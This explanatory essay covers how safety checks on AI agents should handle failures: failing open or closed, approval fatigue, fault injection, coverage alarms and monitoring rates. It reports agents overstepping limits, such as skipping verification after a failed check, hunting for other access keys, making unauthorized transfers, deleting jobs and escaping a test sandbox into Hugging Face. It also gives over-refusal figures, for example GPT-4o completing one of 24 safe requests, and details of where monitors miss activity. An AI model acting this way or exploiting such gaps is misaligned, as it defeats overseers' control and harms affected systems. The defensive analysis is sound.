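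The test also shows how many blocks a strict policy can add. The program wrongly blocked 3.0% of harmless prompts. About 10% of the model's replies weren't valid JSON, but Park and colleagues recovered the decisions from them with a more tolerant parser. If the program had instead blocked every prompt that got an invalid reply, as a literal reading of its policy requires, it would have wrongly blocked about 13% of harmless prompts, assuming bad formatting was equally common on those. The tolerant parser reduced the number of wrong blocks caused by failing closed without weakening the policy.

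For cybersecurity work, OpenAI advises failing closed, but it treats uncertainty differently from failure. If an action is ambiguous or high-risk, the harness should pause it until a person explicitly approves it. OpenAI also advises developers to limit the agent's access to files, networks and accounts independently of the review, which reduces the damage if the review fails open by mistake.

The case for failing closed is stronger when the content of an action can make the check fail, for example through its length or unusual characters. An attacker can then trigger failures on purpose, and past failure rates are a poor guide to how often that will happen. This reasoning applies less to a provider outage, unless the attacker can cause or wait for one.

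Choosing to fail closed isn't enough if another part of the program has already hidden the failure. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang et al., 2026) examined 496 places where 40 open-source agent systems call a language model. Among the cases where the code permitted what it should have forbidden, 44% involved failing open. One policy checker turned every failure into "allow", so later guards that would have failed closed on an error never received one.

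Another system in the study, a research agent called STORM, blocks a user's topic when its check fails in one way and approves it when the check fails in another. STORM asks a model whether the topic is appropriate and requests the answer "Yes." or "No." If the request raises an error, STORM tells the user that the input is inappropriate. But it approves the topic after any reply that doesn't begin with "No", including a refusal or a lowercase "no". A developer who tested it by disconnecting the network would see it fail closed, and might never discover that it treats a refusal as approval.

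### The case against failing closed

Blocking actions whenever a check fails lets one broken check stop all the work. *AuthGuard-R* acknowledges that its robots may become unavailable when the gate, the network or even the clock fails. The expired logins that disabled auto mode's classifier caused small outages of this kind. Detailed accounts of larger outages caused by agents' gates are hard to find, but this is weak evidence that such outages are rare, because people may be less likely to publish accounts of blocked work than of deleted files.

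The harm from a wrong block also depends on what the agent can do next. Anthropic designed auto mode so that an agent whose action is denied can look for a safer way to do the task. If a wrong block only leads to one more attempt, 10 may be too high a value for that harm. With a value of 1, blocking is better than a review in the 5.7% example. During an outage, however, every alternative that needs the same check fails too, so the agent can't recover this way. Blocking therefore does the most harm when the whole check is down, which is also when a failure is the weakest evidence about any particular action.

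#### Approval by habit

Asking a person when a check fails may add little protection, because people often approve without reading. Anthropic reported that users accept 93% of permission prompts, and a later figure was 97%. These rates don't prove that users are careless, since a careful user would also accept nearly everything if nearly every action were harmless. In an experiment, paid testers refused only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands, which is better evidence of carelessness.

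In the 5.7% example, a review is worthwhile only if the reviewer catches at least 35% of the harmful actions, far more than those testers did. Prompts after failed checks should be rare in this example, at about one in 190 actions. People may read rare prompts more carefully, but having fewer prompts doesn't guarantee better decisions.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. One group approved every action individually, another relied on a model's review, and a third set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. The third group saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but blocked 20 percentage points less of the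 overreach than the first group. Most of the rules people chose were "ask", and users in this group had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that ran.

The study shows that sending an action to a person is a weak safeguard if the prompt gives the person little reason to refuse. It doesn't show that fewer prompts caused the worse decisions, because the designs differed in several ways. After a failure, the prompt should state which check failed, what it was meant to catch and what the action would change. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also suggests showing whether the user could undo the action. For the deletion, "`old-results` has no backup" would be more useful than the command alone.

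#### Switching the check off

Users who find a check too disruptive can often turn it off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents misusing files. In 80 of them, a contributing factor was that the user had turned on automatic approval, often called "YOLO mode", rather than answer hundreds of prompts per session. The study covers only cases where something went wrong, so it doesn't show how often users make that choice or how many come to no harm.

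In the million-action example, failing open lets 300 harmful actions through because of failures, while turning the check off lets all 1,000 through. So a strict policy that drives users to disable the check can be worse than failing open. Users who approve actions automatically may still be watching, though. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users approved actions automatically more often but also interrupted the agent more often. Interrupting works well when an agent is slowly going in the wrong direction, but it may come too late to prevent a deletion.

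#### Choosing by cause

Much of the dispute over whether a gate should fail open or closed disappears once the gate can respond differently to each kind of failure. The table gives reasonable starting points for a check meant to stop harmful actions.

| Failure | What it suggests about the action | If a person is available | If nobody is available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider outage or expired login | Nothing | Retry, then ask about irreversible actions | Run reversible actions and hold the others |
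| Timeout on one long input | Somewhat more risk, because an attacker can lengthen the input | Retry once, then ask | Retry once, then block |
| Refusal by a safety filter | More risk, although harmless topics also cause refusals | Ask | Use a check from another provider, or block if there is none |
| Missing or broken rule file | Nothing, but a retry won't help | Alert the rule's owner and ask | Alert the owner and hold the actions that the rule covers |

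Claude Code's `onFailure` setting has one value for all of a hook's failures, so a wrapper script would have to make these distinctions. An operator who has measured failure rates should use the calculation instead of the table's rough judgments.

### Treating every abstention as a failure

When a check has a narrow scope, stopping every action that lacks a verdict, to guard against a broken check, costs more than the harm it prevents. In an earlier example, the secrets rule abstained on 970 of 1,000 commands and crashed on 10. Suppose *h* is 5.7% for the crashes, and the chance of harm is 0.1% for the commands outside the rule's scope. Reviewing the 10 crashes costs 20, while letting them continue would cost 57, so review saves 37. For the 970 abstentions, review would cost 1,940 and blocking about 9,700, while letting them continue would cost only 97.

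The reviewer would also have to find the 10 crashes among 980 prompts. Someone who has approved hundreds of harmless commands in a row is unlikely to examine the next one carefully, so the extra reviews could make the useful ones less careful.

Yan built a program that handles abstentions and failures the same way. A second language model assigns each tool to categories such as deleting or spending, and the program then applies the user's rules. It prompts the user when no rule applies, the model has low confidence, the model's answer is invalid, or the request to the model fails. This is safer than letting all four cases through. However, the user should perhaps write a rule if none applies, but should wait or repair something if the model is down.

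The study with 113 participants used a simpler setup in which five of the 18 actions fell outside the four categories and ran automatically. If those five actions had also produced prompts, the group with standing rules would have seen 15.9 prompts instead of 10.9, close to the 18 that people saw when they approved every action individually. The rules would then have saved very little effort.

A strict gate also encourages the owners of narrow checks to hide their abstentions. If the gate blocks every test command because the secrets rule has no verdict, the easiest fix is to make the rule return "allow" for everything outside its scope. The gate then receives approvals for commands the rule never assessed, which makes missing checks harder to find. In Claude Code, such an approval can also skip the ordinary permission prompt.

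### What agents do after something fails

An agent often keeps working after a check fails, so the gate's response should account for what the agent may try next. Anthropic describes two incidents from its internal log. In one, a deployment command failed a preliminary check, and the agent tried again with an option that skips verification. In the other, an agent ran into a login error and began searching files for other access keys. Neither incident shows malicious intent, but an agent that treats errors as obstacles to its task can try to work around a failed safety check just as it would work around a missing file.

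AgentAbstain, the benchmark of paired tasks by Liu and colleagues, offers broader evidence. In 97 of its 263 pairs, the agent could discover the flaw in the task only while working. The flaw was one of three kinds:

- A necessary tool returned errors whenever the agent called it.
- Tool results contradicted each other or the user's instructions.
- The agent came across a new risk, such as a "do not delete" label.

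The right response was to stop, ask or report the problem, and agents did so in 62.6% of 1,637 runs. In 27.6%, the flaw appeared in a tool result and the agent went on anyway, either taking the critical action or delivering a report without a warning. These runs made up 74% of the unsuccessful ones, so most of the mistakes happened after the agent had the information it needed. In most of the other unsuccessful runs, the agent never came across the flaw. The share of runs in which the agent went on despite the flaw ranged from 17.5% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 38.1% for MiniMax M2.5, though newer models may do better.

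The agents handled broken tools better than conflicting evidence. On average, the 17 models got both versions right in 56% of the pairs with a broken tool and 28% of those with conflicting evidence. An error message is hard to misread, but an agent has to compare two results to notice that they disagree. This suggests that a harness should report a failed check explicitly, although agents may still mishandle a clear message.

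AgentAbstain tests how agents handle failing tools and conflicting evidence, so the 27.6% does not estimate how often they exploit a broken check. The agent calls the tools itself and sees what they return, whereas a gate runs its checks separately and may not tell the agent that one has failed. A few individual cases are more like a failed check. Two models noted that a required verification tool was missing and then made unauthorized transfers of $500. Another avoided a required verifier by using a different tool. These cases are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that an agent can recognize that a safeguard is missing and still go ahead.

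### Enforcing the decision outside the prompt

The simplest way to improve this behavior is to tell the agent to stop if it can't verify something. When Liu and colleagues tried a strict instruction of this kind, the share of pairs that Gemini 3 Flash got right rose from 40.1% to 62.9%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro improved by a similar amount. But Gemini 3 Flash also held back needlessly on 11.5% of the sound tasks, up from 5.4%, and Claude Opus 4.7, which was already cautious, became too cautious. The instruction therefore needs separate testing with each model.

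In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) argue that an instruction can't be the only safeguard because anything that enters the agent's context can weaken it. For example, a web page might lead the agent to act as if the usual rules don't apply. A check that runs between the agent's request and the tool applies to every call, whatever is in the agent's context, and an operator can make it stricter for risky tools without changing the model.

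They tested the idea on 144 simulated requests in personnel management and computer operations. In 120 of these, the agent should have paused because information was missing, the state of the system was unconfirmed, or the user hadn't authorized the action. The other 24 were safe to carry out. Each agent ran under three conditions: no safety policy, a policy in its prompt, and checks outside the prompt. The table gives the share of hazardous requests stopped, followed by the share of safe requests completed.

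| Model | No policy | Policy in the prompt | Checks outside the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% / 79.2% | 83.3% / 4.2% | 90.0% / 91.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.7% / 29.2% | 75.8% / 8.3% | 90.0% / 79.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% / 45.8% | 81.7% / 62.5% | 90.8% / 91.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.8% / 91.7% | 63.3% / 83.3% | 87.5% / 75.0% |

With the policy in its prompt, GPT-4o completed only one of the 24 safe requests. The researchers call an agent that achieves perfect safety by refusing everything "broken". The checks outside the prompt stopped more hazardous requests for every model. The improvement in completed requests is harder to interpret. Some of it probably came from an extra instruction, given to the agents in that condition, not to ask again once the user had confirmed an action. With only 24 safe requests, each one also changes the completion rate by about four percentage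 points.

Failed checks give another reason, beyond these numbers, to enforce rules outside the prompt. If the classifier crashes before `rm -rf old-results` runs, a message asking the agent to be careful leaves the decision to the agent, while a gate holds the command whatever the agent decides. But one of the checks in *Designing for Doubt* is a language model that judges whether the user has authorized the action. It can time out like any other check, so the code around it needs its own failure policy.

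Stopping the agent also makes investigation harder because, as Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian point out, a justified pause and a crash look the same from outside unless the system records the reason. They recommend logging the time, the blocked tool, the unmet condition, the user's message, what the system did next and the outcome. For a failed check, the unmet condition is getting a valid evaluation, and the gate's result record supplies the details. The agent can then wait or work on something else, and the user knows whether to answer a question or repair the check.

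## Finding checks that have stopped working

Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day. The deletion rule gives a verdict on 100 of them and abstains on the rest. Then an update removes the rule's file, and the rule crashes on every action. If the gate logs both abstentions and crashes as silence, silent results rise from 9,900 to 10,000 a day, about 1%. If the number of actions varies by 5% from day to day, silent results normally change by about 500, so nobody would notice another 100.

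If the gate counts failures separately, they rise from almost none to 10,000, and the first hour alone adds more than 400.

### Counting results and matching them to actions

For each check, the gate should count verdicts, abstentions, failures and expected runs that never started. Separating the failures by cause makes repairs faster, since thousands of crashes suggest a problem with the rule file, while a few hundred refusals suggest a safety filter is responsible.

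These counts miss any failure that the check reports as an abstention, as the script without `jq` does. They also miss actions that bypass the gate. To find those actions, the operator has to compare the gate's results with an independent record of what the agents did, such as the operating system's log of commands.

Matching each action to its result reveals missing results that comparing totals can overlook. If 200 of 10,000 actions bypass the gate and the harness submits 200 others twice after a timeout, there are still 10,000 results. Each action needs its own ID, because an agent may run the same command many times.

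Sometimes no such record exists. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026), a security blog's summary of the company's report, describes an employee whose AI use Anthropic wasn't logging. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started subagents with permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted many jobs. Anthropic learned about these agents only because of the deletion. It believes the subagent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record that could confirm this.

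### Alarms on a fall in coverage

A fall from 100 verdicts a day to none can set off an alarm even if the log doesn't separate failures from abstentions. The operator has to decide how long a check may go without a verdict. If verdicts arrive independently and at a steady rate, the chance of seeing none in a period that should contain *m* of them is

e^(−*m*).

At 100 verdicts a day, the deletion rule should give about 8.3 in two hours, so the chance of getting none in a given two-hour block is about 0.02%. An alarm that examined every two-hour block would go off by mistake about once a year. A rule that gives two verdicts a day would need to go about four days without one to provide similar evidence, and a rule that gives one a month would need to go eight months.

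Agents don't work at a steady rate. An afternoon of testing may include no deletions, which would set off the alarm even though the rule works. The operator can avoid most of these false alarms by measuring coverage only over commands that start with `rm`, where the deletion rule should nearly always give a verdict. If five such commands in a row get no verdict, the operator has good reason to investigate.

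This alarm needs a baseline. If a hook has never started because of a mistake in its filter, its coverage has always been zero and can't fall. The alarm also misses a broken check that approves everything, because an approval counts as a verdict.

### An action that the check must deny

The standard EICAR test file lets users check an antivirus scanner without handling real malware. It is a harmless string of 68 characters that antivirus makers have agreed to detect as if it were a virus. If a user saves the file and gets no warning, something is wrong with the scanner or its settings.

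An operator can build an equivalent for an agent's checks. To test the deletion rule, the operator could add an empty directory called `check-test` to the protected list. Every 15 minutes, a scheduled job submits `rm -rf check-test` through the same harness that the agents use. The test passes only if the deletion rule itself returned a denial and the directory still exists afterwards. If the test accepted a denial from any check, one from the classifier could hide a failure of the deletion rule. Checking that the directory still exists would have exposed the Patchwork fault, in which the log recorded denials for actions that went ahead.

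With tests every 15 minutes, at most about 100 actions run between the moment the rule stops working and the next test. Occasional failures are harder to find this way. If a check fails on a random 1% of actions, the 96 tests in a day have a 62% chance of finding at least one failure, whereas a failure count would show about 100. The operator needs separate test actions for whether the classifier can read a long conversation and whether a safety filter refuses certain topics, because a short deletion command tests neither. The operator should also include an action that the check must allow, because a check that denies everything would pass every other test.

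AI laboratories have published few examples. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concerns a July 2026 cybersecurity evaluation in which the company's models escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. OpenAI's planned improvements include "automated probers" that regularly test whether its controls work.

Anthropic reported a one-off test of its monitoring pipeline in April 2026. In the pipeline, a model flags suspicious transcripts, then later stages filter out 95% of the flags and summarize the rest for researchers. Anthropic inserted five transcripts from a staged exercise into a day of real traffic, and the later stages surfaced four. With five transcripts, the true rate of surfacing such cases could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 99%. Anthropic regularly updates the filters without measuring how many real problems the new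 version discards. A standing test would help detect those losses.

A test should follow the result all the way to the person who has to act on it. Anthropic's monitor twice correctly flagged a model that had inadvertently deleted many jobs on a cluster, and both flags would have counted as successes in the monitor's own statistics. But the later stages didn't pass the flags on, probably because they focus on more dangerous behavior.

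The same kind of test works for an isolated environment, or sandbox. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models reached real systems because a misconfigured test environment was connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) now asks outside testers to verify the sandbox before every evaluation. A simple first check is to attempt an outside connection, which should fail if the sandbox is isolated.

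### Breaking a check on purpose

A test action shows whether a check works, but not what the gate does when the check fails. To find that out, the operator can break the check on purpose, which is called *fault injection*. The missing-script test for Claude Code hooks is one example. Testing a single fault isn't enough, because a system can handle one fault correctly and fail open on another, as the research agent STORM did.

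The values in the middle column come from the result format for the deletion example.

| Fault to introduce | Value the gate should record | Mistake this can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Rename the rule file | `crashed` | An error handler that returns "no decision" |
| Delay the reply past the time limit | `timeout` | A gate that treats a late answer as an abstention |
| Return an empty reply, then half a JSON record | `invalid_output` | A parser that reads a missing field as "false" |
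| Return a refusal with a success code | `refused` | A program that looks only for error codes |
| Remove the check from the configuration | `not_started` | A gate without a list of expected checks |
| Shorten the conversation | `incomplete_input` | A harness that doesn't report the cut |

For each fault, the operator submits a harmless command that the check would normally examine, such as deleting an empty directory, so that nothing is lost if the gate fails open. The operator then looks at whether the command ran, what the gate logged, which message the agent received and whether the alarm reached anybody. These tests cover only the faults that somebody thought of, and the results hold only for the software versions tested, so the operator should repeat the tests after updates to the check, the harness or the model.

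Once a check is in use, different faults call for different methods.

| Fault | Failure count | Matching actions to results | Coverage alarm | Test action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check crashes on every action | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Check crashes on 1% of actions | Yes | Yes | No | Often only after a day or more |
| Script abstains because `jq` is missing | No | Only if the check returns a fingerprint | Yes | Yes |
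| Check never loads | Only with a list of expected checks | Yes | Only if it used to load | Yes |
| Check approves everything | No | No | No | Yes |
| Some actions bypass the gate | No | Only with an independent record | No | Only if the test takes the same route |

### Counting webhooks that fail open in Kubernetes

The Kubernetes server counts how often a webhook fails open under the policy `Ignore`. The code documentation on pkg.go.dev lists the function that records these cases, added in version 0.24.0 of the library. Cloudera's *apiserver_admission_webhook_fail_open_count metric* reproduces the counter's description. The counter has one label for the webhook's name and another for its type, which is "validating" for webhooks that only accept or reject requests and "mutating" for those that can change them. An operator can therefore see which webhook failed open and set an alarm for any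 increase in the count.

Under the `Fail` policy, the server rejects a request when the webhook call fails, so an outage could look like a burst of policy violations. The counter in Cloudera's *apiserver_admission_webhook_rejection_count metric* has an error label that distinguishes the two. Its value is `calling_webhook_error` if the call failed, `apiserver_internal_error` if the server had a fault, and `no_error` if the webhook actually denied the request.

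A third counter, described in Cloudera's *apiserver_admission_webhook_request_total metric*, covers webhook requests in general. The operator can compare it with the webhook's own count. Kyverno, a policy engine that runs as a webhook, keeps such a count, described in its *Admission Requests Count*. If the server's count rises by 10,000 in a day and Kyverno's by 9,400, about 600 requests never reached the point where Kyverno counts them. Kubernetes also records when authorization webhooks fail open, according to the code documentation in *package metrics*.

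These figures cover only failures that the server can detect. A webhook that answers "allow" to every request causes no errors, and one deleted from the configuration receives no calls that could fail.

The counters themselves can also stop working. Kubernetes promises not to add or remove labels on its stable metrics, but Cloudera's pages list all three of these counters as alpha, so an upgrade might remove a label that an alarm depends on. Counters with labels often don't appear until the first event, so a missing fail-open counter can mean either that nothing has failed or that the metrics aren't arriving. Breaking a test webhook on purpose shows which it is.

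An operator who fails open can also search afterwards for policy violations that got through. Styra's *Fail Open Mitigation* recommends letting validating webhooks that apply to all resources fail open, then counting the objects that violate a policy. This works because a forbidden configuration usually stays in place until someone removes it. A similar search could find a password that an agent wrote to a file while the secrets rule was down, but it wouldn't restore `old-results`.

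### How an evaluation should report failures

Suppose evaluators test a monitor on 200 harmful and 2,000 harmless transcripts. The monitor never abstains, but it fails on 20 of the harmful transcripts and 40 of the harmless ones. It flags 162 of the remaining 180 harmful transcripts and 20 of the remaining 1,960 harmless ones.

| Treatment of failures | Harmful transcripts stopped | Harmless transcripts stopped |
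|---|---|---|
| Left out | 90% | 1.0% |
| Counted as approvals (fail open) | 81% | 1.0% |
| Counted as denials (fail closed) | 91% | 3.0% |

No gate could achieve the results in the first row, because a gate has to do something with the 60 failures. The evaluators should publish the other two rows, with the number of failures in each group and their causes. The overall coverage of 97.3% doesn't show that the monitor failed on 10% of the harmful transcripts but only 2% of the harmless ones. The evaluators should also state whether they retried failed requests, since an operator who doesn't retry will see more failures.

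Many laboratories' monitors work *offline*, which means that they review an agent's actions after it has taken them. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from a research organization that studies AI governance, recommends that companies report:

- the share of model outputs they monitor, for each type of deployment
- the share of staged attacks that reach a human reviewer
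- the share of those that the reviewer escalates
- the time between an attack and its detection

The staged attacks also have to resemble real ones. The shares of transcripts that are monitored, flagged and kept by later filters should be considered together because the losses at each stage compound. If a company monitors half of its agents' work, the monitor flags 90% of the harmful transcripts it reads, and later filters keep 80% of those, reviewers see only 36% of all harmful transcripts. A company could also include the share of transcripts on which the monitor failed, since these failures reduce the total in the same way.

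GovAI found the existing reports insufficient. It criticized Anthropic for reporting how often the monitor flags staged attacks but not how often those attacks get through the whole pipeline. Anthropic's test with five inserted transcripts partly addresses this, but the sample is very small. OpenAI reported that its monitor caught everything that employees had independently flagged, which is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious cases.

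### How much agent activity laboratories monitor

Anthropic has published sampling rates for its offline monitors, which cover most internal users. One monitor reads only what the agent wrote, while the other also reads the material the agent was responding to. These were the rates in April 2026:

| Traffic | Agent's output only | Input and output |
|---|---|---|
| The most common agent harnesses | All replies with extended reasoning | 25% of exchanges with tool calls that take an action |
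| Other traffic with signs of tool use | 5% of replies with extended reasoning | 0.2% |
| All traffic | No general sample | A further 0.02% |

A monitor with a low sampling rate can still check part of most long sessions. If it samples each of an agent's ten actions independently, the chance that it checks at least one is 94% at a rate of 25%, but 2% at a rate of 0.2%. By August, roughly half of the text from agent harnesses reached the second monitor at some point, according to rud.is.

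The April report also stated that this pipeline didn't cover most evaluations, and the incidents disclosed in July took place during evaluations. Anthropic later acknowledged that it had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts after the fact. A letter from the office of US Representative Casar cites Anthropic's account that the earliest incident happened in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic started reviewing the transcripts on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. By the end of August, Anthropic had extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents.

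OpenAI had a similar gap. Its monitoring of agents' written reasoning had concentrated on internal coding rather than research work such as the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the agents' first commands on Hugging Face's servers to July 11, but OpenAI began investigating only after a security alert on July 19. One of its teams had seen agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who responded to an outage in early July didn't know how significant this activity was.

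OpenAI estimates that its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. This estimate may be optimistic, because the company had used hindsight to make its reviews better at recognizing this behavior. Staff are also supposed to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm. OpenAI is building a way to end evaluations when nobody answers the page, so that human review would also fail closed.

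In September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced "universal monitoring" inside the company for GPT-6 Astra and similar models, and monitoring of all tool-using requests in Astra's external deployment. These statements describe where the monitor runs, which limits how many requests can receive a verdict. If the monitor failed on 2% of requests, at most 98% would receive one.

An even longer gap affected contractors' chats with Anthropic's models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers that block dangerous biology content didn't run on these chats for eleven months, ending in April 2026. The setting that switched off the classifiers also switched off the log of what they flagged. Anthropic later ran another classifier over the transcripts it had kept. Excluding deliberate tests, this classifier flagged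 62 transcripts, and Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in them.

The traffic was about 400,000 exchanges a day. Working classifiers that flagged only one exchange in 100,000 would have produced about four flags a day, so a week without any would have been a clear warning. But an alarm triggered by a fall in coverage would not have gone off if the classifiers had never run on this traffic. A daily test message that the classifiers had to block would have exposed the gap on the first day.
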